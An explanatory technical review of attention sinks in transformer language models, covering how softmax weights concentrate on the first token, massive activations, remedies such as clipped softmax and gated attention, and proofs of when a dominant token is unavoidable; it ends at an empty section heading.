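# Softmax normalisation, dominant tokens and the scaling of attention in transformers

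## How attention weights are computed, and what a dominant token is

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by repeatedly mixing information between its positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some form of it. Units called attention heads do this mixing. For each position, a head computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions available to it, with positive weights that add up to one.

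In most trained models, much of the attention weight goes to one or a few tokens that carry almost no information. Very often this includes the first token of the text, whatever that token happens to be. Researchers call such a token an attention sink or, more plainly, a dominant token.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector for each one in a learned table. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta used in much of the research, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to a token's vector instead of replacing it.

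*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds the opposite, so a head whose output is close to zero leaves the token's residual stream almost unchanged.

Attention blocks carry information between tokens, while the feed-forward block works on each token separately. In the original design, the feed-forward block multiplies each token's vector by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Recent models mostly use a variant called SwiGLU, which computes two projections of the input, passes one through a smooth nonlinear function, multiplies the two entry by entry and then multiplies the result by a final matrix.

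Most current models also rescale the input to each block. The usual method is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) as a simpler form of the older layer normalisation, without the step that subtracts the mean. It divides a vector h of n entries by its root-mean-square size:

RMSNorm(h) = h / √((h₁² + … + hₙ²) / n)

The normalised vector always has length √n, however long h was. Each entry is then usually multiplied by a learned factor. Suppose one of 4,096 entries is 2,600 and the others are about 0.2. The root-mean-square size is then about 41, and dividing by it reduces the large entry to 64 and the others to about 0.005. In the common "pre-norm" arrangement, only the copy that enters the block is normalised. The residual stream stays unnormalised, and its entries can grow very large.

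### One attention head, step by step

Each head has three learned matrices, which turn a token's normalised vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The logit, or raw score, of token i's query against token j's key is

zᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. The division keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and they suspected that such large scores would push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and learning slows. Many models also make the logit depend on position, for instance by rotating queries and keys by an angle that grows with distance along the text.

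Softmax turns the logits into weights, and the weights combine the value vectors into the head's output:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zᵢₘ),  oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

In this example, the text is "The cat sat", the head has d = 4, and the last token's query is q = (2, 1, 0, 1). The value vectors have only two entries, for brevity.

| Token | Key | q·k | Logit | exp(logit) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
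| The | (2, 1, 3, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (0.1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (2, 1) |
| sat | (0, 1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (−1, 3) |

The output is 0.844 × (0.1, 0) + 0.114 × (2, 1) + 0.042 × (−1, 3), or about (0.27, 0.24). "The" has 84% of the weight but contributes only 0.08 to the first entry and nothing to the second, because its value vector is short.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from all three scores in the table would shrink every exponential by the same factor and leave the weights unchanged. Even when a query matches no key well, its weights still sum to 1.

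In a language model that predicts the next token, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. A causal mask enforces this by setting the logits for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials zero. Every later token can therefore attend to the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so A₁₁ = 1 in every head.

The heads in a layer work in parallel. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer, and Llama 2 7B has 32 in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in all. Another learned matrix maps the heads' outputs back to the width of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head independently adding a vector to the stream, so we can ask what a single head contributes.

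### The discovery of attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* after encountering a practical failure. A model generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and keeping only the most recent ones saves memory in a long conversation. When they tried this with Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book, keeping 1,024 tokens, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40.

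To test whether the first four tokens of a book matter because of their meaning, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four newlines. Perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original tokens, which suggests that their position matters and not their content. The damage from dropping these tokens varied greatly between models. In a similar test with 2,048 stored tokens, dropping them raised perplexity from about 15 to 460 for MPT-7B, but only from about 12 to 18 for Falcon-7B.

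In attention maps from Llama 2 7B, heads in all layers above the bottom two gave heavy weight to the initial token. Removing that token takes away a large part of the softmax denominator, so the weights on all the remaining tokens rise sharply. In MIT HAN Lab's 2025 retrospective, *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Xiao recalls borrowing the word "sink" from graph theory, where it means a node with incoming edges and no outgoing ones. The retrospective also credits earlier observations, including a 2019 finding by Clark and colleagues that BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions, puts a surprising amount of attention on full stops and on the separator token between passages.

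### Measuring dominance

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines sinks formally. For ε between 0 and 1, position s is an ε-sink for a set of queries if every query i in the set gives it weight Aᵢₛ ≥ 1 − ε. A perfect sink has ε = 0 and receives all the weight. In the example above, "The" is a 0.16-sink for the single query from "sat". The definition depends only on the weights, not on what the head is doing.

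For whole models the usual measure is the sink ratio of Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head they average the weight on the first token over all T queries in a sequence:

α₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₁ + … + A_T1) / T

The sink ratio is the share of heads, across all layers, in which α₁ exceeds a threshold ε. A larger ε makes this criterion stricter, the opposite of its effect in the formal definition. Gu and colleagues mostly use ε = 0.3 and T = 64. A head that spread its weight evenly over the visible tokens would have α₁ of about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times an even split. They concede that the choice of 0.3 has no principled basis. The ratio also tends to fall as sequences get longer, so figures are comparable only at the same ε and T.

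By this measure, dominant tokens are normal in trained language models. The table gives sink ratios in per cent for ordinary text, tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and a single random token repeated 64 times.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
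| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

For Llama 2 7B, 92.5% is about 950 of the 1,024 heads. Random tokens lower the ratio only somewhat, so the sink does not depend on the text making sense. The zeros occur because, in models that encode only relative position, identical tokens at the start of a text have identical vectors in every layer, so no head can distinguish the first from the rest. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, which keeps its first token distinguishable.

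Other papers use different measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable with these. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, cite a finding that in Llama and similar models the first token is often the top-weighted token in 98% of heads, which is a weaker condition than holding a set share of the attention. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, apply the 0.3 threshold to each layer separately and count a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half the heads pass it. That layer can depend on the prompt. In Qwen3, a Chinese open model, a sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of their prompts and at layer 7 for 40.

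### Short value vectors and massive activations

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes three properties that tend to occur together in sink tokens. They take a disproportionate share of attention, and in the heads where they do, their value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Their residual-stream vectors are also much longer than other tokens' in all but the first and last layers. The paper illustrates this in Llama 3.1 8B with two short sentences about summer and winter, where the dominant token is the marker the tokeniser places at the beginning of the text.

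The short value vectors are the most surprising of the three, since a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. Gu and colleagues also found them in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's keys are short too. The token still gets high logits because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports small value vectors for dominant tokens across most heads and layers of Llama 2 7B. Dominant tokens in language models regularly have short value vectors, but the definition of a sink doesn't require them, and in some vision models dominant tokens have value vectors of ordinary length.

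A handful of entries make the residual-stream vectors very long. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) names these entries massive activations and loosely defines them as values whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. In one layer's output in Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of roughly 40,000 values qualified, all in entries 1415 and 2533 of the vector. These massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In Mixtral-8x7B the largest value was 7,100, and the massive activations were again in two fixed entries.

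Massive activations and high attention weight mostly fall on the same tokens. An and colleagues report a 95% overlap in Llama 2 7B. This overlap does not show which one produces the other, or whether either depends on the other.

### Which tokens, and in which models

Whether a token develops massive activations depends mostly on its position. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each vocabulary token at the start of the input in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so later in the input. The tokens that did not develop them at the start were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data.

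Beyond the first position, models differ. Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted them by where massive activations occur:

- only on the starting token, as in Llama 2 13B and GPT-2;
- on the starting token and the first full stop or newline, as in Llama 2 7B;
- on these, on other punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of", as in Llama 2 70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B.

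The case of Mistral-7B is less clear than this list suggests. According to *House of Cards* (2024), its massive activations are on the first full stop, not the starting token, unless the text opens with a beginning-of-sequence marker, in which case the full stop has none.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) collects reports of dominant tokens in models with several position-encoding schemes and with none, and in vision, multimodal and diffusion language models. Fesser and colleagues found that in vision transformers, which treat an image as a grid of patches, the dominant token is a special summary token in early layers and an image patch in deeper ones. In one such model, some heads had a dominant token for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

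Dominant tokens are weak or absent in some models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined ten models that take both images and text. In seven of them, dominant image tokens held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image, and in the other three at most 12%. Ran-Milo notes that sinks do not appear in models with gated attention, where an explicit learned multiplier can reduce a head's output, or in models based on Mamba, an architecture that largely replaces attention. Other newer models still show the phenomenon. Yang and Song tracked first-token sinks in recent Qwen and GLM models and in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes massive activations as pervasive.

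Xiao and colleagues attributed the sinks to softmax, because the weights must add up to one and a head therefore has to put weight somewhere even when no token holds useful information. That is plausible, but the sinks could also be a by-product of how models are trained. The first question is therefore whether the sum-to-one rule causes the dominance, and under what conditions. The second is whether, as An and colleagues argue, weight on a token with a short value vector acts as a scale factor that increases or decreases the rest of the head's output depending on the input.

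## Why a head that should add nothing puts its weight on one token

The usual explanation for dominant tokens is that heads specialise, so they often have nothing to add. A head that links pronouns to earlier names, for example, has nothing to add at most other tokens. Its best output there would be zero, which leaves the residual stream unchanged. Softmax weights always sum to one, so the head cannot output zero by giving every token zero weight. It can still come close by putting nearly all its weight on a visible token with a very short value vector.

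That token's logit must then exceed the others by a wide margin. Suppose a query sees n keys, the dominant token has logit M and every other token has logit 0. The dominant token's weight is

A = e^M / (e^M + n − 1), which gives M = ln[(n − 1) × A / (1 − A)]

With 1,000 keys and every other logit at 0, a token must have a logit of ln(99 × 999), or about 11.5, to get 99% of the weight. The required logit is 9.1 for 90% and 13.8 for 99.9%, so each tenfold cut in the leftover weight raises the required logit by roughly 2.3. If the dominant token's value vector is zero and the others have length 1, a weight of 99% on the dominant token limits the head's output to a length of 0.01.

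### Outliers in BERT and the no-op hypothesis

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) were the first to set out the argument in detail, in *Quantizable Transformers*. They credit two 2019 studies of BERT, by Clark and colleagues and by Kovaleva and colleagues, with the idea that a head attends to separators and punctuation as a "no-op" when its function does not apply. They wanted to run transformers with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 levels. If one activation is 735 and the levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 735, each step is about 2.9, and rounding erases most of the differences between ordinary values.

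To find out where such outliers come from, they fine-tuned BERT-base on a sentence-comparison task and recorded every value in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 that was more than six standard deviations from the mean. Over 97% of these outliers were at separator tokens, full stops and commas, and they occurred in only a few entries of the vector. The entry with the most outliers, number 180, is in the slice that the third attention head handles. That head gave almost all its weight to separators and punctuation, whose value vectors were small, so its output was close to zero. For some inputs, it moved part of the weight to other tokens and updated only some positions.

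A small vision transformer behaved similarly. Its outliers were mostly at uninformative background patches, and a head in the next layer gave most of its attention to the same patches. The value vectors of these patches were shorter than those of other patches, but not as close to zero as in BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues thought this difference might be due to the model's size (22 million parameters) or its shorter training.

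From this they built a four-step hypothesis. Some heads need to leave some tokens unchanged, and they do it by attending to common, uninformative tokens with small value vectors. Concentrating the weight on those tokens requires a wide range of logits, and giving any other token a weight of exactly zero would require an infinite range. Because layer normalisation rescales the input to attention, the preceding feed-forward block must produce very large values to create a wide enough range. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training always has some gradient that makes these large values larger.

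### Clipped softmax and gated attention

Bondarenko and colleagues tested the hypothesis by giving heads easier ways to output nothing. Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1:

clip((ζ − γ) × softmax(z) + γ, 0, 1), with ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0

When γ is negative, small weights become exactly zero and pass back no gradient. The other remedy, gated attention, multiplies each head's output at each token by a number between 0 and 1, which a small linear layer computes from the token's vector. In BERT-base the gates add less than 0.009% to the model's size.

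They trained BERT, a 125-million-parameter version of the language model OPT, and the vision transformer from scratch with each method. The table gives perplexity for the language models (lower is better) and percentage accuracy for the vision transformer. The largest activation is the maximum in the attention layers' output, averaged over the validation set.

| Model | Attention | Full precision | Largest activation | 8-bit |
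|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT | clipped | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT | gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M | standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125M | clipped | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125M | gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| Vision | standard | 80.75 | 359 | 69.24 |
| Vision | clipped | 80.89 | 73.7 | 79.77 |
| Vision | gated | 81.01 | 79.8 | 79.82 |

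Gating worked in all three models and in two larger versions of OPT. At 1.3 billion parameters, it cut the largest activation from 428 to 67 and the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still well above the full-precision 12.2. The outliers remained when the gates started almost fully open, and the model performed worse when they started almost closed. This is good evidence that large activations depend on the lack of a direct way to output zero. It is less direct evidence about dominant tokens, because the study measured the size of activations, not the share of attention that any token received.

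The clipping results are harder to interpret. Bondarenko and colleagues conclude that the ability to produce exact zeros is what matters. In BERT, γ = −0.03 reduced the largest activation to 20, but γ = −0.003 left it at 688, close to the standard model's 735. Yet both settings allow exact zeros. With γ = −0.003 and sequences of 128 tokens, if one token holds 62% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, clipping sets all the others to zero. This requires a logit gap of only 5.3 between that token and each of the others.

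The two settings differ more in how they treat an even split, which gives each of 128 tokens a weight of 0.0078. At γ = −0.03, clipping removes every weight below 0.029, so a head can output exactly zero by making all its logits equal, without any dominant token. At γ = −0.003, an even split keeps 62% of the total weight. The benefit may therefore come from giving heads this simpler way to output zero. That would also fit a further experiment, in which Bondarenko and colleagues set γ to −α/T for sequences of length T. They found that values of α between 2 and 4 worked across lengths, and all of these values put the cut-off above the even share of 1/T.

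Clipping failed on OPT. It lowered the largest activation, but the distribution of activations became much more heavy-tailed and the 8-bit perplexity rose from 21 to 37. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation, but the causal mask may be the reason. In BERT every query can attend to the whole sequence, but in OPT an early token may have only ten keys to attend to. An even split then gives each key a weight of 0.1, which is above a cut-off suited to 512 tokens.

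### Miller's extra one in the denominator

Evan Miller made a similar argument in a 2023 blog post, "Attention Is Off By One", which drew on the Qualcomm team's findings. He described softmax attention, in a phrase that MIT HAN Lab quotes, as a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed". His proposal was to add 1 to the denominator:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(zᵢₘ))

The weights can now sum to less than one. The change is equivalent to adding a token whose logit is always 0 and whose value vector is zero. PyTorch, a widely used software library, already had an option to do this by appending an all-zero key and value.

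Miller's change still requires a wide logit gap. To put 99% of the weight on the invisible token when there are 1,000 real keys, a head must give every real key a logit of about −11.5, which is the same gap as before. However, no real token now has to have a short value vector or stand out from the rest. A head can lower all its logits together if its keys share a common direction. *Softpick* (2025) notes that Kaul and colleagues later tested the modified softmax in trained models.

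### The derivation by An and colleagues

An and colleagues give a fuller version of the argument in an appendix, but caution that it outlines a logical connection and does not capture the full dynamics of training. They start by requiring a head's output for some token x to be approximately zero. They argue that the weighted sum of value vectors must then cancel out, which requires highly concentrated weights. They then use the formula above, in which the weight on the dominant key approaches 1 as M grows. In their account, concentrated attention produces steep gradients in the key and value matrices, and the feed-forward block amplifies the resulting extreme values. These values end up in a few entries of a few tokens, which leaves most of the vector undisturbed.

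The derivation by An and colleagues has some gaps. They say that first tokens and punctuation marks need little updating and also receive the attention. But the token that needs no update supplies the query, while the dominant token supplies the key, and they are usually different tokens. The fact that a full stop needs little updating doesn't explain why a noun should attend to it. The argument works better if the premise is about pairs of heads and queries, so that a particular head can have nothing to add to any kind of token.

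An experiment by Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, illustrates this version of the premise. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of random tokens that ended with a predictable pair. A head that learns to predict such pairs has nothing to contribute among the random tokens, and at those positions second-layer softmax heads gave most of their weight to the first token.

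According to the appendix, outliers emerge mostly in deeper layers, but according to the paper's main text, they originate in the second of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. More importantly, cancellation does not require a head to concentrate its weight on one token, and softmax alone does not make it do so.

### Softmax on its own spreads attention out

If all logits are equal, every token gets a weight of 1/n. More generally, if all logits lie between −B and B, no weight can exceed

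e^(2B) / (e^(2B) + n − 1)

For B = 3, this limit is 0.29 with 1,000 tokens and 0.004 with 100,000. A head whose logits stay within fixed bounds therefore loses the ability to concentrate its weight on one token as the text gets longer.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that in every softmax head of a standard transformer, all the attention weights shrink in proportion to 1/n as the input length n grows. Their proof assumes a finite set of possible input vectors and heads that attend to the whole context. The layers are continuous functions, and attention only averages vectors, so the queries and keys stay within a bounded region however long the input is. The logits therefore have fixed bounds too, which limits how many times larger one token's weight can be than another's.

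They also trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, as its attention spread more evenly across the items. Sharpening the softmax whenever the weights looked too diffuse raised accuracy with 16,384 items only to 14.0%.

The bounds matter at realistic lengths. Veličković and colleagues gave about 4,000 tokens of program code to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the spread between the highest and lowest logits in each head. The average was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, with a maximum of 32.74. A weight of 99% on one token among 4,000 keys requires a spread of at least 12.9. With a spread of 5.82, one token could get at most about 8% of the weight among 4,000 keys, compared with 84% among 64. This may partly explain why the sink ratio falls as sequences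 get longer. On these figures, most heads have too small a spread for a near-total sink at 4,000 tokens, though some clearly have enough.

Developers of long-context models counter the spreading by scaling up logits as the context gets longer. Chen, Lin and colleagues report in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* that the Qwen models, SSMax and SWAN-GPT multiply logits by a factor proportional to log n, while YaRN uses (log n)². Log n seems a natural choice because the logit gap that a dominant token needs also grows like log n. A weight of 99% takes a gap of 8.7 with 64 keys, 11.5 with 1,000 and 16.1 with 100,000.

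Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each token's score is 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, and all scores are multiplied by γ log n, where n is the number of tokens. As n grows, attention becomes uniform if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), and each token attends only to itself if γ is above that value. With ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 tokens, the weight on the token itself is about 3% at γ = 1, 50% at γ = 2 and 97% at γ = 3. Real heads are more complicated, and Chen and colleagues note that the critical scaling is √(log n) in another analysis, which treats the scores as correlated random numbers.

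The sum-to-one rule only requires the head to put its weight somewhere. The model has to learn to put that weight on one token, which takes a larger logit gap in longer contexts.

### Other ways to output zero

A head could instead spread its weight evenly and rely on the value vectors to cancel. If n value vectors have length 1 and unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 1/√n, which is 0.03 for 1,000 tokens. That is small enough for many purposes, and even weights require no logit gap. But with four tokens the length is 0.5, and averaging over more tokens doesn't shrink any component that the value vectors share.

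In a causal model, a head that gives equal weight to all visible tokens can output zero at every position only if every value vector is zero, which makes the head useless. The first value vector must be zero because it is the only one visible at the first position. The first two must sum to zero, so the second is also zero, and the same argument applies to each later token. Uneven weights could happen to cancel nonzero value vectors, but the head would need a different set of weights for every text, and each token's value vector depends on that token's own residual stream, not on the query.

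A head could also add almost nothing if all its value vectors were small, but all queries share those vectors, so the head would also add almost nothing at the positions where it is useful. Other heads or the feed-forward block could subtract an unwanted output afterwards, but this would use capacity and require them to predict that output accurately.

Putting the weight on a single key with a short value vector avoids these problems. The other tokens keep their full value vectors, and changing one logit switches the head on or off for each query. In a causal model the first token suits this role because every later query can attend to it. These advantages alone don't prove that a model must use this solution, and Ran-Milo's necessity theorem needs further conditions to prove it.

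### Whether gradients drive the logits apart

An and colleagues say that backpropagation through softmax produces steep gradients for dominant keys. The derivative of softmax points the other way:

∂Aⱼ/∂zₖ = Aⱼ(δⱼₖ − Aₖ)

Here δⱼₖ is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the dominant token's weight A with respect to its own logit is A(1 − A), which is largest at A = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.0099 at A = 0.99 and 0.001 at A = 0.999. All the other derivatives also approach 0 as one weight approaches 1, so the gradient of a nearly saturated softmax is close to zero.

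When the head should add nothing, the gradient vanishes even faster. Suppose the loss is half the squared length of the head's output, the dominant token has attention weight A and a value vector of zero, and the weighted average of the other value vectors is w. Gradient descent then raises the dominant token's logit at a rate of A(1 − A)²‖w‖². This rate is greatest when A is one third, and is about 1,500 times smaller when A is 99%. Veličković and colleagues suggest that a similar effect is one reason why logit spreads stay moderate in trained models.

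The claim that gradients are steep is more plausible for the value vectors. The gradient for a token's value vector is the sum of the gradients at every query's output, each multiplied by the weight that query gives the token. A token that gets 99% of the weight from 1,000 queries receives almost the full gradient from each of them. These contributions can add up to a large update, though they may point in different directions and partly cancel. An and colleagues do not separate the gradient through the value vectors from the gradient through softmax.

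Bondarenko and colleagues, and An and colleagues in their main text, make the weaker claim that the gradient never reaches zero. This is correct, since finite logits never give a weight of exactly 0 or 1, but a nonzero gradient can still have little effect. In the zero-update example, once the weight is close to 1, ten times as much training would add only about 1.15 to the logit if gradient descent acted on it directly. In practice, training uses optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so small but consistent gradients can have more effect than this calculation implies.

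Varre and colleagues propose another reason for concentration, which does not assume that the head needs to output zero. They point out that even if a head needs to add some constant vector, a uniform pattern could supply it as well as a single token could. They study a model with one list of scores and a matrix of value vectors, trained together so that the output points in a fixed target direction. If uⱼ measures how far token j's value vector points in that direction, the scores change at a rate proportional to

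Aⱼ(uⱼ − Σₖ Aₖuₖ)

A token with an above-average value vector thus gains weight relative to the others. Each value vector is also updated at a rate proportional to its token's weight, so the leading token's value vector improves fastest. For the logistic loss, which is common in classification, Varre and colleagues prove that all the weight eventually goes to the token that led at the start. With squared error the concentration is only partial, because the gradient shrinks too soon. Concentration does not occur with sigmoid or ReLU attention, which compute each token's weight separately and so have no average to subtract.

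This fits MIT HAN Lab's suggestion that the first positions begin with slightly higher scores, which training then amplifies. The proofs assume a single fixed target and continuous gradient descent without adaptive step sizes, so they do not carry over directly to a language model. In Varre and colleagues' model, the winning token's value vector also grows as it takes over the output, whereas dominant tokens in language models usually have short value vectors. The model can explain the tendency to settle on one token, but explaining the short value vectors still requires something like the zero-update argument.

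## What has been proved about when a dominant token is unavoidable

A head can conveniently output zero by putting its weight on one token with a short value vector. This may not be the only way in general, but Ran-Milo proves that it is for one particular task. Any softmax attention layer that solves this task accurately must give the first token nearly all its weight wherever the output should be zero, however the layer was trained.

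### The trigger task

The task is modelled on heads in real models that act when a particular kind of token appears and otherwise add almost nothing. Each sequence has at least four tokens, and each token is a vector of at least five entries. Entry 1 is 1 for the start marker in first position and 0 elsewhere. Entry 2 marks the trigger, which appears once, at a random position j after the first. Entry 3 marks the remaining tokens, called ordinary tokens. The other entries hold random content, drawn independently from a continuous distribution with a bounded density, except in the start marker, which has no content.

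The layer should output zero at every position except the trigger. There it should output the mean of all tokens from position 2 up to and including the trigger. In this example the trigger is third:

| Position | Token | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | zero |
| 2 | ordinary | (0, 0, 1, 0.5, −0.2) | zero |
| 3 | trigger | (0, 1, 0, 0.1, 0.4) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) |
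| 4 | ordinary | (0, 0, 1, −0.7, 0.6) | zero |

The loss is the worst error that the model f makes on any possible sequence x, at any position i, where yᵢ is the correct output:

L(f) = sup over x of maxᵢ ‖yᵢ − f(x)ᵢ‖

A softmax layer can bring this loss as close to zero as we like. It gives the start marker a value vector of zero, attends to the marker from ordinary tokens, and attends evenly to everything else from the trigger. Ran-Milo's Theorem 1 rules out any solution with a substantially different pattern at the ordinary tokens. For any positive ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every one-layer softmax model with a loss of at most η satisfies

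Aᵢ₁ ≥ 1 − ε at every non-trigger position i

with probability at least 1 − δ over the sequences.

### Why the other tokens cannot take the weight

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an accurate model gives the first token less attention weight than this. Let W be the product of the layer's value and output matrices, so that a token x with attention weight A adds A·Wx to the output.

1. The first position can attend only to itself, and its correct output is zero. The start marker's Wx therefore has length at most η.
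2. If an ordinary token x comes second, the output there should also be zero. The marker contributes at most η and the error is at most η, so the weight on x times the length of Wx is at most 2η. A similar calculation with three tokens gives a limit of 4η when one ordinary token attends to an earlier one. Adding a key to a softmax never raises the weight on another key, so these limits also hold in longer sequences.
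3. Suppose that in some fixed share of sequences, an ordinary token before the trigger gives the marker a weight of at most 1 − ε. The rest of the weight falls on ordinary tokens, and at least one of them must get some minimum weight γ. Its Wx is then no longer than 4η/γ. As η shrinks, W must crush this token almost to zero.
4. W must crush a whole set of tokens that occurs with positive probability. Because the content has a bounded density, this set contains two tokens, z and z′, that differ by a fixed amount in one content entry and are otherwise identical.
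5. Place z, and then z′, between the marker and a trigger t. The correct outputs at the trigger are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2. But the marker and the crushed token contribute almost nothing, so both of the model's outputs lie close to the line through Wt. With at least two content entries to choose from, we can pick z and z′ so that the correct outputs differ in a direction away from this line. The error therefore cannot approach zero.

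The proof needs one more step for positions after the trigger. When the trigger comes second, the correct output is the trigger, so Wx for the trigger must have length at least 1 − 2η. Later tokens can then give the trigger a weight of at most 4η/(1 − 2η), or about 4% for η = 0.01. Moving the trigger to the end produces an equally likely sequence, and the first part of the proof applies to that sequence.

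Ran-Milo notes that the argument uses only two properties of softmax. The weights must add up to at least some positive constant, and adding a key must never raise the weight on another key. Miller's modified softmax, with the extra 1 in the denominator, lacks the first property because all its weights can approach zero together.

Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, give a shorter proof that needs only non-negative weights that sum to one. In every token after the first, entries 2 and 3 add up to 1. If the first token has weight A, the weighted sum of the other tokens has entries 2 and 3 adding up to 1 − A, so this sum is zero only if A = 1. W cannot erase a nonzero sum either, because the correct outputs at triggers span every direction that these tokens span. The result is a bound for every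 sequence, without the exception of probability δ:

Aᵢ₁ ≥ 1 − Cη

For tokens with five entries and content spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the formula gives a C of about 40. A worst-case error of 0.001 then guarantees a weight of at least 96%.

### ReLU attention and deeper models

Theorem 3 shows that the task does not require a dominant token. Ran-Milo constructs an exact solution with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to one. The score of query i against key k is entry 2 of xᵢ times the sum of entries 2 and 3 of xₖ. For an ordinary query, entry 2 is zero, so all the weights and the output are zero. For the trigger, every token scores 1 except the marker, which scores 0. Dividing the scores by j − 1 then gives the mean. Plain ReLU attention does not include this division and cannot compute averages without it.

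Unlike softmax weights, ReLU weights can be exactly zero and don't have to sum to one. The exact zeros aren't what lets ReLU avoid a dominant token, because the bound proved by Súkeník and colleagues also applies to rules that produce exact zeros, provided the weights sum to one.

Theorem 2 covers several layers of single-head softmax attention, with no residual connections or feed-forward blocks. When the trigger is at position 3 or later, with high probability at least one layer must give the first token a weight of at least 1 − ε from at least one ordinary position. The stacked layers compute a weighted average of the inputs, multiplied by the product of all their W matrices. If no layer had a sink at position 2, the second token would keep a weight of at least ε in each of D layers, and so at least ε^D overall, and the argument for one layer would apply.

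This result is much weaker than Theorem 1. The error must be small compared with ε^D, which is 10⁻³² for ε = 0.1 and 32 layers. The proof also uses only position 2, where the query can attend to just two keys, so it doesn't establish that one token dominates across the text.

The experiments show more than the theorems prove. Ran-Milo trained models on sequences of 16 tokens until every error in a batch was below 0.01. Over 1,000 test sequences, a one-layer softmax model gave the first token almost all the weight at every non-trigger position, with hardly any variation. A ReLU model reached similar accuracy while giving the first token almost no weight at those positions. The deeper models had residual connections and several heads per layer. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads, all four heads had strong sinks. In one with four layers of four heads, every layer had at least one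 head with a sink, but one head in the last layer gave the first token almost no weight. No head in the ReLU models developed a sink.

### A more general link between sinks and zero output

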